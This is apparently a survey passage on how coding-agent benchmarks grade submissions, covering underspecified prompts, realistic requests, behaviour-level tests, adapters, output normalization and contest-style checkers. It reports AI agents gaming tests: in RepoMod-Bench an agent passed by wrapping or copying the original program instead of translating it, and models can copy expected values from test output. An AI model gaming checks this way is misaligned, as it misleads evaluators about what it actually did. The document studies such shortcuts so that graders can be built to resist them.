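The obvious objection is that this advice brings back unfair grading. We can test this with Aggarwal and Hu's thought experiment by considering whether every competent developer who read the prompt would have blocked changes outside the folder. One reader of the post doubted it. The reader wrote that a reasonable developer might agree that the program should block them eventually but leave that out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. The prompt also requested only a minimal clone. So the requirement wasn't obvious even to the people discussing it, and a test for it would fail some reasonable work.

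But the missing safety property differs from a missing class name. A solver can work out that a program shouldn't touch unrelated files by thinking about what the program does and what could go wrong, but it can't work out the name `TokenBucket` that way. When a detail is arbitrary, leaving it out of the prompt mostly rewards models that remember the original change. The advice therefore makes sense only for requirements that a solver could reason out, not for names and formats.

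The same reader suggested what may be a better repair. The reader guessed that the success rate would probably rise a lot if the prompt described the clone as production code for a billion-dollar startup. The builder can describe the circumstances without stating the rule. A line like "people will run this on projects they downloaded from strangers" would give every competent developer a reason to protect other files. This would make the test much fairer, and the solver would still have to work out that those files need protection. The guess would be easy to test.

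Another option is to score foresight separately. Patel and colleagues did this with defects that maintainers later fixed, so their benchmark doesn't depend on one person's idea of what is obvious. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) gives models the same projects with prompts ranging from a vague request to a complete specification. In the vaguest setting, where the model can question a simulated user, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the missing constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower overall. Finding out what someone wants and building it seem to be partly separate skills, and a single pass rate doesn't distinguish them.

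A task can still be hard when the prompt states every requirement, provided the tests check those requirements. Meeting them takes more than "simple instruction following" suggests. GPT-5 mini broke two instructions that were in its prompt, and Yao and colleagues found violated requirements in about a third of the submissions that had passed.

### What people type

The third drawback is that benchmark prompts stop looking like real requests. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) measured the difference using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first request from each session, kept those that asked for new code or debugging, and removed text that the user had not written, which left 718 prompts. They then used GPT-5.4 to sort the content of these prompts, and of those in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro,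 into the fields of a typical GitHub issue.

| | Real prompts | Benchmark prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement with little or nothing else | 88% | 7% |
| Bug reports that state the desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Feature requests that give a motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |

"Little or nothing else" allows for leftovers such as links and dates. The real prompts mainly lack certain kinds of information. They are not especially short, averaging 1,427 characters compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in the benchmarks. 87% of them have a casual tone, while 94% of the benchmark prompts are formal.

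To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues made a family of prompts for each of 381 benchmark tasks. The prompts in a family share a task and a reference solution but differ in content and style. For one Django task, the realistic prompt is a single sentence asking for a `skip-checks` option on the `runserver` command.

Seven models solved fewer tasks with the realistic prompts, with an average loss of 6.4 percentage points. The losses ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They were larger for bug fixes (9.1 on average) than for feature requests (3.7). MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second. The study didn't include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and their losses could be different.

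Four of the models then attempted versions with different parts missing. Rewriting the full prompt in a casual style had no significant effect on any of them. Content mattered much more:

| Removed from the prompt | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Bug fixes: additional information, environment details and steps to reproduce the bug, all together | 1.8 points |
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 8.0 points |
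| Feature requests: motivation | 3.4 points |

The loss from removing desired behaviour was significant for all four models, but the loss from removing motivation was significant only for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

These numbers depend on how Kim and colleagues handled the extra fields in the SWE-Bench Pro tasks. According to the appendix, they merged the requirements into the problem statement before sorting the text, so the requirements could be cut like the rest of it. They gave the agent the interface field unchanged, as a separate document. The realistic prompts for those tasks therefore still came with the class and function names that the tests expect, which real users are unlikely to provide.

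This may help explain why the loss is so much smaller than in the SWE-Bench Pro ablation, where the interface was also removed and passes fell by two thirds. The comparison is loose, since the two experiments used different models and limits, and many RealSWE tasks come from Verified.

The feature requests probably changed less than the bug reports. A feature prompt always keeps the description of the requested change, which by definition includes the desired behaviour. Many of the SWE-Bench Pro requirements would fit that definition and so would not be cut. The loss of 3.7 points may simply mean that those prompts kept most of their useful content.

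The hidden tests also stayed the same while the prompts lost information. If the exact text of a log message was sorted under desired behaviour, then removing that field makes a correct fix with different wording fail. Some of the 8.0 points therefore probably come from correct fixes that the tests rejected. Kim and colleagues conclude that leaderboard scores overestimate how well models handle real requests. That may well be true, but the experiment can't show by how much unless a tolerant grader regrades the failures.

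*Saving SWE-Bench* (2026), by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, took a similar approach earlier, using patterns from real developer interactions to rewrite existing benchmark tasks as realistic user requests. Kim and colleagues point out that this rewriting changes several properties of a prompt at once. A lower score could therefore come from the missing information or the new style. The RealSWE families were designed to separate the two, and the results suggest that missing information is the main cause.

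### Written specifications

The usual reply to the complaint about realism is that professional teams do work from written specifications. *SWE-Bench Pro*, for example, justifies its requirements as a simulation of standard engineering practice, but also concedes that real tasks can be underspecified and that a setting without requirements could be interesting.

The data behind RealSWE support this reply more than the headline figure suggests. Kim and colleagues removed 523 requests that consisted of plans written by Claude Code in its planning mode, which left 718 prompts. They had good reason to do so, since they wanted to know how people write, but those plans are also real input to coding agents. Had they been kept, they would have made up 42% of the collection, and assuming all of them were detailed, the share of sparse requests would have dropped from 88% to about 51%. A detailed prompt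 may therefore be a fair imitation of what an agent receives after some planning, even though it is unrealistic as something a person would type.

A team writes an ordinary specification before the code exists, so it mostly describes what the software should do. People write a benchmark's requirements list after the code and its tests are finished, so they can easily copy details that no one would have decided in advance. A real specification should include some names, such as those of a public interface that another team's code will call, but probably not `Batch.add_items`.

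Prompts are therefore more usefully distinguished by whether they state wanted behaviour or structure than by their length. In RealSWE, models scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher, depending on the model, when a bug report included the desired behaviour than when it had leftover details in its place. Similarly, when Li and colleagues replaced the code of the hidden tests with a plain-language summary of the required features, without source code or assertions, the benefit of the tests shrank by only 4%. The agents may still have been able to run the tests and learn from the error messages, so the summary may not account for all of the remaining benefit. Even so, the result suggests that describing the behaviour can provide much of the benefit without showing the solver any code.

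Such a description makes the task easier, probably more so than a list of files would. That is a problem if the benchmark is meant to measure how well an agent guesses what people want, but not if it is meant to measure how well an agent builds what they ask for, because the description is then part of the request.

For the rate limiter, the builder could write "never send more than 5 requests in any one second, and make a sixth request wait". This answers both questions the original sentence left open, and the solver can still choose any design that meets the limit. But as long as the hidden test imports `TokenBucket`, the prompt has to name the class and its file.

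## Testing behaviour, and adapters for differing interfaces

A builder who doesn't want to name `TokenBucket` in the prompt has to stop testing it directly. A behaviour-level test checks what the software does by using the same functions, commands or web addresses that its users would. The solver can then arrange the code behind them in any way.

To rewrite a structural test like this, the builder works out which visible effect the original developer wanted to protect, and measures it where it leaves the program. For the rate limiter, the builder measures it at the server that receives the requests.

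### Counting requests at the server

The new test starts a small web server on the same machine and has the client call it 100 times, about once every 40 milliseconds. The server records when each request arrives.

```python
def test_client_keeps_to_the_limit(server):
    session = Session()
    start = time.monotonic()
    for _ in range(100):
        if time.monotonic() - start > 4:
            break
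        try:
            session.get(server.url)
        except Exception:
            pass
        time.sleep(0.04)
    assert 15 <= server.arrivals(first_seconds=4) <= 25
```

The test uses only two names from the project, `Session` and `get`, and both existed before the change. The prompt leaves open whether a sixth request should wait or raise an error, so the test allows both. The `try` lines ignore a refused request. If the client makes its caller wait, all 100 requests would take about 19 seconds, so the clock check ends the loop early. The lower bound of 15 rules out a client that sends nothing, which would satisfy any upper limit.

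The upper limit is harder to choose because two limiters set to the same rate can send different numbers of requests. At five requests per second for four seconds, the window inside `Session.get` sends 20. A token bucket that holds five tokens and starts full can send up to 25, the first five plus another 20 as it refills, so a limit of 20 would reject the reference solution.

The number 20 would be a hidden requirement, like the import of `TokenBucket`. It is correct only if "5 requests per second" is a hard cap, which the prompt doesn't specify. This requirement is also harder to spot than a missing name, because the failure looks like a client that sends too many requests.

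| Submission | Arrivals in four seconds | Limit of 20 | Limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window inside `Session.get` | 20 | Passes | Passes |
| Token bucket that `Session.get` uses | Up to 25 | Fails | Passes |
| Token bucket that `Session.get` never uses | Nearly 100 | Fails | Fails |
| Evenly spaced requests, but 6 per second | Up to 25 | Fails | Passes |

As the last row shows, a client that runs 20% too fast now passes under the looser limit. Measuring for ten seconds would catch it, because the token bucket sends at most 55 requests in that time, while the fast client sends about 61. The builder could also remove the ambiguity by writing "never more than 5 requests in any one second" in the prompt and checking every one-second stretch, but would then have to change the reference solution too.

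The prompt should also name the argument that sets the limit, in a line such as "callers set the limit with `Session(max_per_second=5)`". The test passes only if a plain `Session()` has the limit, but a solver might add an optional argument and leave existing callers unlimited, which is a sensible way to change a library that other people already use. That solution would fail with nearly 100 arrivals. A builder who wants to try a second rate, to catch a limiter with 5 hard-coded, also needs a way to set the rate. The added line specifies much less than the description of `TokenBucket` that the old test needed, and it covers only what callers type.

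### Loosening tests that already exist

Writing a new test for every task takes time, so a builder with hundreds of tasks may prefer to edit the existing tests. Aggarwal and Hu used Claude Opus 5.5 to edit the SWE-bench Verified tests that their two judges flagged as too strict. The model received the prompt, the tests, the reference solution and the judges' notes on the offending lines. It could edit code only within the original test change and couldn't add, rename or delete a test.

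One of its edits turns a structural check into a behavioural one. In django-11790, a login form has lost the `maxlength` attribute, which limits how many characters a user can type. The original test checks the form object for the integer 255, while the edited test checks the form's HTML for `maxlength="255"`. Many submissions had stored the string '255' instead, as another part of Django does, and the resulting HTML is the same. Of 23 failed patches, 22 passed the edited test.

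An edited test had to meet three conditions:

1. At least one of the task's target tests still fails on the unrepaired project.
2. The reference solution passes everything.
3. Submissions that passed the original tests still pass.

The model produced valid edits for 93 of 108 tasks. It made no edit for the other 15, and its output stated that their tests matched the prompt. The median edit changed 11 lines, and the model calls cost about $7 in total, so loosening tests is cheap compared with writing them.

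These conditions don't stop a test from becoming too loose. The issue in pylint-4661 is a request to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts it under `~/.local/share`. The original test requires the cache directory instead, and none of the top 30 submissions passed it. The edited test accepts almost any absolute path containing "pylint", as long as it isn't the old location or directly in the home directory. All 30 submissions passed the edited test, including one that used the location in the issue. But a wrong path like `/tmp/pylint` would pass too, as Aggarwal and Hu point out.

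Aggarwal and Hu also measured what happens when a model loosens tests that were fine. They told the model to relax one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. The model declined one task and edited the tests for the other 78. Of the 417 failed patches for those tasks, 29% then passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Yet 76 of the 78 edits met the three conditions. A builder who relies on the conditions alone will therefore miss most cases of excessive loosening, and also needs to check that the edited test still rejects some known wrong solutions.

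*SWE-ABS* (2026) uses such solutions in the repair itself, running the tests on variants of a patch, some equivalent to a correct fix and some wrong. When the tests reject an equivalent variant, a model loosens them, and when they accept a wrong one, a model writes a new test to reject it. According to Aggarwal and Hu, the strengthened tests reject about 20% of the patches from top Verified submissions that the original tests had accepted. A builder can thus loosen and tighten the same test suite, and the wrong variants give some protection against loosening it too far.

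### DeepSWE and its audits

A benchmark can avoid inherited tests if people invent its tasks. Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, released in May 2026, has 113 original tasks in five programming languages. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the tasks are based on 91 open-source projects, and the graders are hand-written programs that check observable behaviour. Shi (2026), a Datacurve engineer, says in the talk *DeepSWE* that many of the task writers are maintainers or core contributors of those projects.

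The prompts average 2,158 characters, roughly half the length of those in SWE-Bench Pro, though RealSWE found that they are still longer than real ones. The reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with about 120 added lines in SWE-Bench Pro, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. So a task can require a long solution without a long list of names and signatures in its prompt. Shi concedes that some prompts still hint at a method so that agents can make progress.

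Datacurve's two rules are that the graders test the behaviour the prompt describes and that they accept any solution whose observable behaviour is correct, whatever its internal names or structure. The first rule guards against tests for features the prompt never mentions, and the second against tests that require a particular design. Neither rule requires the tests to cover everything in the prompt, so the submission with the faulty array slices, described earlier, could pass.

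The write-up of Shi's talk gives an example of such tests. The function `runHook` has to run code that a caller supplies, whether that code finishes at once or takes a while. One test supplies code that finishes at once. The other supplies code that waits 10 milliseconds before recording a result, then checks that the result is there when `runHook` finishes. A version that starts the slow code without waiting for it fails the second test. The solver can use any helpers, but the tests import `runHook` from `hooks.js`, so the prompt or the existing code has to include both names.

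Datacurve contrasts this with a SWE-Bench Pro task whose tests call a helper named `parseRpmQfLine`. The helper reads one line of output from `rpm -qf`, a Linux command that reports which software package a file belongs to. A builder could instead test the program from outside by installing a fake `rpm` command that prints prepared lines, running the whole program and checking which packages it reports. That test accepts any correct parser, but takes more work to set up than calling the helper directly.

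To compare the graders, Datacurve took 30 tasks from each benchmark and ran ten coding-agent configurations three times on each task, for a total of 900 trials per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each submission was correct. Its verdicts differed from the test results on 32% of the SWE-Bench Pro trials and 1.4% of the DeepSWE trials.

The 32% consists of 24% in which the tests rejected work that the analyst considered correct, and 8% in which they accepted work that it considered wrong. Both are shares of all trials, not error rates among correct or wrong solutions. For example, if the tests passed 40% of the trials, then 32% of the trials were correct and passed, and 24% were correct and failed. The tests would have rejected 24 out of every 56 correct solutions, or 43%, and accepted 8 out of every 44 wrong ones, or 18%.

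The comparison calls for caution because Datacurve sells training data and judged its own benchmark against a competitor's. The analyst can also be wrong, and the write-up of Shi's talk notes that disagreement with a model is not a true error rate.

The 900 trials also come from only 30 tasks, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. If one task has a broken grader that rejects every correct solution, it can affect up to 30 trials, or 3.3% of the total. Datacurve's 1.4% amounts to about 13 trials, so a single bad task could have more than tripled it. The gap between 32% and 1.4% is too large for one or two tasks to explain, but the low figure is little evidence of how many of the other 83 DeepSWE tasks are sound. OpenAI's later estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken also supports a high error rate for that benchmark, although it counts tasks and not trials.

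Days after the release, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, applied a simpler check to all 113 tasks by running each reference solution through its own grader. All 113 failed at first because the test machine lacked a Docker component that the graders need. After Kim fixed this and ran everything again, four reference solutions still failed, and they failed again when Kim ran each one alone.

Kim doesn't claim to know why. The tasks may be broken, the tests may be unstable, or the software environment may have changed since Datacurve built it. Any of these problems could go unnoticed in Datacurve's comparison. A random sample of 30 tasks would miss all four tasks about 29% of the time. The check used no model, took less than an hour and cost under a dollar, so a builder has little excuse for skipping it.

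### Tests at the edge of the program

In each of the 21 tasks in *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), an agent must translate an entire program into another language. A test that imports a function works in only one language, so the benchmark includes only programs with a command line or web interface. Each test supplies input and compares the output with the original program's. The same 11,616 tests can therefore grade an implementation in any language.

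They converted the projects' existing tests to a common format, removed those that depend on internal debugging features or a single platform, and required the original program to pass every remaining test.

The prompt needs to state very little. For `jq`, a tool that processes JSON data, the agent translates C into Go and receives a command that builds the program and another that runs it:

```text
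go build -o gojq ./cmd/gojq
./gojq
```

The grader uses the same commands. They fix the name of the finished program and one folder, and the agent can organise the rest as it likes. The agent also has the original program's full source code, which settles every option, output format and error message. This makes the method unusually fair, but most tasks don't come with an existing program that shows exactly what to do.

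However, the agents found ways to pass the tests without translating the programs. In an early trial with ten programs, OpenAI's Codex passed 99.5% of the tests. For five of the programs it had written a wrapper that ran the original, which behaves the same as the original when tested from outside. For two more it used an outside library or copied an existing project, and only the remaining three were real translations.

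*RepoMod-Bench* now forbids these shortcuts in the prompt, but behaviour-level tests can't check this rule because it concerns the code's structure. To block some shortcuts, the builder can, for example, delete the original program before grading, so that a wrapper has nothing to run. A copied library would still pass, and finding it would take a separate check of the code.

The cause of a failure is also harder to identify with tests from outside. One agent's translation of `tokei`, a tool that counts lines of code, failed 96% of its tests because of an off-by-one error in the counting. The rest of the translation may have been good, but almost every output contained a wrong count. That is acceptable when a task needs a single verdict, but if the share of passed tests is used as a training reward, it is a crude measure of how much of the work is right.

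Some programs produce a description of a result that the builder can inspect instead of running anything. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) does this with code that sets up cloud services on Amazon Web Services. The code generates a template that lists the services and how they connect, and the tests examine the template. Two solutions with different loops and helper functions both pass if their templates contain what the prompt asks for, and nobody has to pay for real servers.

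A model drafts each task by hiding a piece of working code and writing a prompt and tests for it. The draft then goes through these steps:

1. The hidden code has to pass the tests.
2. A second model checks whether the prompt is complete, whether the tests allow different implementations, whether each test is fair, and whether the tests together cover the prompt.
3. If it approves all four, a third model makes the same check.
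4. If either objects, the first model revises the task.
5. Human experts review the result and make any final changes.

If a test might reject a valid implementation, the reviewing models' instructions require them to consider whether to make the prompt more explicit or the test less restrictive. Some finished prompts are made more explicit. One asks for a web interface without a catch-all route and adds "use proxy=False", so the solver knows which argument to set.

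Tarasova and colleagues don't report how many restrictive tests this review found or missed. Some unstated details may remain, judging by one of their experiments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 34% of the 100 tasks in one attempt. A second attempt raised this to 44% when the model was given basic error messages and pass counts, and to 64% when it was given the full test output. Detailed errors help with ordinary debugging, so much of the gain may be legitimate. But Tarasova and colleagues warn that the output often contains the exact values the tests expect, which a model can copy without understanding the problem.

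### Effort, timing and coverage

Behaviour-level tests take skilled work. Even with models writing the first drafts, an engineer on SWE-InfraBench produced about five good tasks a day, and the project needed tens of cloud specialists, partly because most of the open-source projects had no adequate tests to start from. Taking tests from merged changes requires almost no work, and adding a signature to the prompt takes minutes. The extra effort of writing behaviour-level tests is easier to justify for a benchmark of 100 tasks than for a training set of 30,000.

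Tests that measure time can also fail when the code is correct. With a limit of 20, the rate-limiter test would be unreliable even for the strict window. That client sends its 21st request almost exactly four seconds after its first. If the first takes a few milliseconds longer to arrive because the client has to open a connection, the server counts 21 requests within four seconds and the test fails. The limit of 25 leaves the token bucket a margin of about a fifth of a second, which is enough on most machines but not on a badly overloaded one.

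A builder can run the test again after a failure. If a correct client fails once in 50 runs and the failures are independent, two failures in a row should happen once in 2,500. The failures won't be independent if the machine stays busy. A second run also gives a slightly wrong client another chance to pass. At four seconds each, a million runs during training would take 46 days of machine time.

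The usual remedy for slow and unstable timing tests is a fake clock. The test replaces Python's clock with one it controls, moves it forward by a second and checks what happens, without waiting. But Python has several clocks. If the test replaces `time.monotonic` and the solution reads `time.time`, moving the fake clock has no effect on the solution. The choice of clock then becomes a hidden requirement, and the test is structural again. The builder can name the clock in the prompt, replace all the common ones, or accept the four seconds.

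The third drawback is thin coverage. A structural test can call a helper with dozens of unusual inputs in a few milliseconds, while a test from outside may reach the same code only through a long and slow path. Builders will tend to write fewer tests from outside, and each case they leave out can produce a false positive. The server test, for instance, uses one session and sends one request at a time, so it would pass a limiter that breaks when two threads use it at once. It would also pass a client that sends each request and then raises an error before returning the reply, because the `try` lines ignore the error. The project's older tests would probably catch the client's fault, but nothing in the example would catch the limiter's.

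Keeping a few structural tests can make up for some of this, as long as they call only functions that existed before the change or are named in the prompt. Those functions are already part of the interface, so testing them directly doesn't reject any correct solution.

### Adapters

Instead of rewriting a test, a builder can leave it alone and put an adapter in front of it. An adapter is a thin layer that connects a fixed test to solutions with different names or signatures. Suppose a submission contains a working limiter called `Throttle`, in `client/throttle.py`, with a method `allow` that returns True or False. The old test still expects `TokenBucket` and `take`. This adapter connects them:

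```python
from client.throttle import Throttle

class TokenBucket:
    def __init__(self, rate):
        self.inner = Throttle(per_second=rate)

    def take(self):
        return self.inner.allow()
```

The grader exposes this class under the name the test imports, and the submission's code still determines whether each request may go out.

An adapter may rename things, reorder arguments and convert values, but it must not compute the answer. If `take` counted its own calls and returned False after the fifth, the test would pass whatever `Throttle` did.

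Adapters can't bridge every difference in design. The solution with the window inside `Session.get` has no object that reports whether a request is allowed now, so `take` has nothing to call. The adapter would have to copy the stored times out of the session and work out the answer itself, and the test would then be grading the adapter. The server test is the better choice for a task like this, and it needs an adapter only for setting the rate.

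Three different parties can write that small piece.

| Who writes the adapter | What the prompt has to state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The task author, in advance | Nothing | It covers only the variations that the author foresaw |
| The solver, along with the solution | The adapter's file, name and behaviour | The solver can do the real work in the adapter |
| A model, after the submission arrives | Nothing | Each submission needs its own adapter, and the model may repair a fault without saying so |

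A task author could write code that compares the new `Session` constructor with the old one and passes the rate to whichever argument is new. This works for `max_per_second`, `rate` or `limit`. It fails if the solver chose `min_interval`, the number of seconds between requests, because the right value is then 0.2 instead of 5. A person or model reading the submission can see this and legitimately convert the value by writing `Session(min_interval=1/rate)`.

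If the solver writes the adapter, the prompt fixes a small contract and leaves the rest of the code alone. It might ask for a file `grading_entry.py` with a function `make_session(requests_per_second)` that returns a limited session:

```python
from client.session import Session

def make_session(requests_per_second):
    return Session(min_interval=1 / requests_per_second)
```

The test calls `make_session(5)`, so it doesn't depend on the name of the constructor's argument. The build and run commands in *RepoMod-Bench* serve a similar purpose, as does the `agent_code` package in the harder version of *FeatureBench*. The drawback is an extra file that no real user would request. A solver could also put the limiter only in `make_session`, so that the tests pass while ordinary sessions remain unlimited. Restricting the adapter to imports, conversions and a single call would prevent most of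 this, and a short script could enforce the rule.

Having a model write adapters after submission puts the least burden on the solver, but the model needs the closest monitoring. Models that write code tend to fix whatever doesn't work, and here the model must connect the submission to the hidden test without fixing the submission's bugs. It is safer to withhold the test's expected values from the model and give it only the names, arguments and return types it has to connect.

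The builder has to check that an adapter doesn't do the solver's job, whoever wrote it. One check is to run it on the unmodified project, where the tests should fail. For the `TokenBucket` adapter this proves little, because `client/throttle.py` doesn't exist there and the import fails. Known wrong solutions are more informative, especially ones that use the same names as the submission. The builder can copy the submission, change `allow` so that it always returns True, and run the test through the same adapter. If the test still passes, the adapter is doing the counting. A program can make this kind of change for every submission.

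Programmers have automated the writing of adapters before. *Finding Substitutable Binary Code By Synthesizing Adapters* (2017) describes a procedure that tries to substitute one compiled function for another. It runs the first function on test inputs and records the return values and side effects. Then it searches for an adapter that passes the same inputs to the second function and converts what it returns, so that the results match in every test. The adapter is chosen from a fixed family of permitted operations, and the search time depends strongly on the size of that family.

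A fixed family of operations would suit graders too, because a program could then enforce the rule that an adapter must not compute the answer. The family has to be small, both for speed and because an adapter that may add a constant to a return value can hide an off-by-one error in the submission.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well adapters work for grading coding agents. Aggarwal and Hu regraded more than 2,000 failed patches, some of which had failed the original tests because of a missing name. A researcher could write adapters for those patches, rerun the original tests, and have engineers read a sample of the patches that pass and of those that still fail. That would show how many correct solutions adapters recover and how many wrong ones they let through.

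## Special judges, output normalization and model judges

After running a submission, a grader has to check whether the output is correct, and most graders do this by comparing it with a stored answer. If the prompt doesn't specify something about the output, such as the order of a list or how to write a fraction, a strict comparison rejects correct work, just as a test does when it imports a class the prompt never named. The table lists four ways to compare outputs, from strictest to most tolerant.

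| Method | What it newly accepts | What it can wrongly accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Only the stored answer, character for character | The right output from a program that fails on other inputs |
| Output normalization, which converts both outputs to a common form and then compares them | The same answer written another way | An answer that differs in something the conversion erased |
| Special judge, a program that checks whether an output is valid | A different answer that is also valid | An output that breaks a condition nobody programmed |
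| Model judge, a language model that reads the output or the code | An answer that is right in a way nobody foresaw | Work that only looks right |

### Normalizing outputs

Normalization has three steps, and the grader applies the first two to both the submitted output and the stored answer:

1. Parsing turns the text into data, such as words, lists or numbers.
2. Conversion to a canonical form picks one way to write each value.
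3. Comparison decides whether the two results match.

| What may differ | Parsing | Canonical form | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Split the text into words | Join the words with single spaces | Same text |
| Order | Read the items into a list | Sort the list | Same list |
| Number format | Read `1e3` and `1000.0` as numbers | None needed | Close enough |
| Mathematical expressions | Read the notation into a formula | Multiply out and collect terms | The difference simplifies to zero |

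Each step ignores some difference between outputs, and it may ignore only differences that the prompt leaves free. Joining words with single spaces would have passed the solvers who followed the misleading one-space example in the SWE-Bench Pro task. The same step does damage when the spaces carry meaning, as they do in YAML, a common format for configuration files:

```yaml
# File 1
server:
  port: 80
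debug: true

# File 2
server:
  port: 80
  debug: true
```

In the first file, `debug` applies to the whole program, and in the second only to the server. Without the comment lines, both files collapse to `server: port: 80 debug: true`, so the grader treats them as equal. A YAML parser keeps this difference and still ignores spaces that don't matter, such as extra ones after a colon. Using a parser for the actual format is generally safer than editing the text.

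Sorting can go wrong in the same way. If the prompt asks for a list of users with the newest first, a grader that sorts both the output and the expected list before comparing them accepts any order. When order doesn't matter, the grader should compare sorted lists rather than sets, because sets drop duplicates and a program that prints a user twice would pass.

For numbers, a common test accepts a submitted value a when it is close enough to the stored value b:

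|a − b| ≤ ε · max(1, |b|)

The builder chooses ε. For stored values between −1 and 1, the test allows an error of up to ε, and for larger values the allowance grows in proportion. With ε = 0.000001, it works like this:

| Stored b | Submitted a | Difference | Allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.3333333 | about 0.00000003 | 0.000001 | Accept |
| 250 | 250.001 | 0.001 | 0.00025 | Reject |
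| 2,000,000 | 2,000,001 | 1 | 2 | Accept |
| 0.0000004 | 0 | 0.0000004 | 0.000001 | Accept |

The third verdict is fine for a distance in metres but wrong for a count of users, which the grader should compare exactly. The last verdict lets a program print zero for a small probability that it should have calculated. If small values matter, the builder can drop the 1 from the formula and allow an error of ε · |b|, with a separate rule for b = 0.

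Rounding both numbers before comparing them can make a grader reject a nearly equal answer, because the two values may fall on different sides of a rounding boundary. To two decimals, 0.1249999 becomes 0.12 and 0.1250001 becomes 0.13. A grader that checks the difference against a limit can also mishandle NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). In most programming languages, `<` and `>` comparisons with NaN are always false, so a grader that rejects only when the difference exceeds the limit accepts NaN. Accepting only when the difference is within the limit avoids this.

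A grader that simplifies mathematical expressions before comparing them correctly treats x(x + 1) and x² + x as equal. If the question is "factor x² + x", a solver can therefore pass by copying the expression from the question. When a question requires a particular form, the grader has to check the form of the answer as well as its value.

### A prescribed form and a tolerant parser together

A builder can also reduce the need for normalization by prescribing part of the output's form. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods in a benchmark where a model translates plain-English requests into commands for 1,642 security tools. The prompt requires the model to put one command between output tags, where the grader looks for it. The grader then splits the command the way a Linux shell would, treats aliases such as `-h` and `--help` as the same flag, and ignores the order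 of the flags.

The benchmark's partial score for arguments such as file names ignores their order, even when the order matters. One of the benchmark's own examples, `dos2unix -n mac.txt unix3.txt`, converts the first file and writes the result to the second. Swapping the file names makes the command overwrite `mac.txt`, but the swapped command still gets full marks on the partial score. The mistake can lower only a separate score for getting the whole command right. The training reward includes both scores.

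In the hardest setting, the grader also accepts only one tool, although the prompt allows "any appropriate Kali/Linux tool". Li and colleagues tried to prevent this conflict by having a model write requests that fit exactly one command. When the prompt added a list of 20 candidate tools, including the right one, the average share of correct tool choices rose from 72.0% to 95.2%. Most of that gain may come from the easier choice, but in some of the earlier failures the tested model may have chosen a suitable tool that the grader didn't recognise.

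Adding the candidate tools' documentation then raised the share of fully correct commands from 28.3% to 73.1%. Normalizing the output could not have supplied the exact flags and arguments that the models had been missing.

### Special judges and the shortest path

Normalization fails when two correct answers differ in substance. Programming contests, in which a judging system runs submitted programs on hidden inputs, have long dealt with this problem. According to *CodeContests+* (2025), a collection of contest problems with generated tests, the program that compares outputs usually just checks for a match with a stored output, which is typically one of the correct answers when a problem has several.

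For such problems, contest organisers write a special judge, also called a checker. It reads the test input, the contestant's output and the jury's answer. Testlib, a C++ library that many organisers use, passes these to the checker as three separate streams.

Suppose the problem is to find a shortest route from town 1 to town 5 on this map, and to print its length and the towns along the way.

| Road | Length |
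|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2 |
| 1–3 | 1 |
| 2–4 | 1 |
| 3–4 | 2 |
| 4–5 | 3 |
| 1–5 | 7 |

The routes 1-2-4-5 and 1-3-4-5 both have length 6. If the jury stored only the first, an exact-match grader rejects every program that finds the second. Storing all shortest routes isn't practical, because their number can double with every fork, and a map with 30 such forks in a row has over a billion.

A checker avoids this by testing the route itself:

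```python
def check(roads, start, goal, length, route, jury_length):
    if not route or route[0] != start or route[-1] != goal:
        return "wrong: bad start or end"
    total = 0
    for a, b in zip(route, route[1:]):
        if (a, b) not in roads:
            return "wrong: no such road"
        total += roads[a, b]
    if total != length:
        return "wrong: the stated length is false"
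    if total > jury_length:
        return "wrong: a shorter route exists"
    if total < jury_length:
        return "jury error"
    return "correct"
```

Here `roads` holds each road in both directions. The checker needs only the length from the jury's answer, to tell whether the route is a shortest one.

| Submitted output | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6, route 1-3-4-5 | Correct | The roads exist and add up to 6 |
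| 6, route 1-4-5 | Wrong | There is no road from 1 to 4 |
| 6, route 1-5 | Wrong | The road has length 7 |
| 7, route 1-5 | Wrong | A shorter route exists |

Each condition rules out a different wrong answer. A checker would accept the number 6 with any list of towns if it compared only the lengths, and the direct route of length 7 if it checked only the roads.

The "jury error" line handles the case where a contestant finds a valid route shorter than the jury's. The jury's stored answer must then be wrong, but a plain comparison would have marked the contestant's answer wrong. Testlib has a separate verdict for this, and graders for coding tasks would benefit from one too, since OpenAI's audits found many faulty tests.

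A hidden test can contain a small special judge. The original test for scikit-learn-14520 requires a deprecation warning in the developers' exact words. It could instead check that a deprecation warning appears and mentions `copy`. For a compression function, a test could decompress the output and compare the result with the original data, whatever bytes the function produced. But a special judge doesn't help if the test can't find the function.

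### Writing and validating checkers

A checker is a program and can have bugs. In *CodeHacker* (2026), a language model drafts a checker from the problem statement. A second prompt then asks the model to read the checker and propose a test input, with one wrong and one correct output, that the checker will misjudge. Successful cases are added to the prompt for the next draft, and the loop stops after a set number of failed attempts.

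Invalid test inputs can also make a correct program fail. If a problem allows at most 1,000 towns and a test has 2,000, the program may crash. *AutoCode* (2025) therefore has a validator, a program that discards any input that breaks the problem's stated limits, which reduces false negatives. A generator then makes varied inputs to reduce false positives. For tasks in which the submission exchanges several messages with the judge, an interactor replaces the checker.

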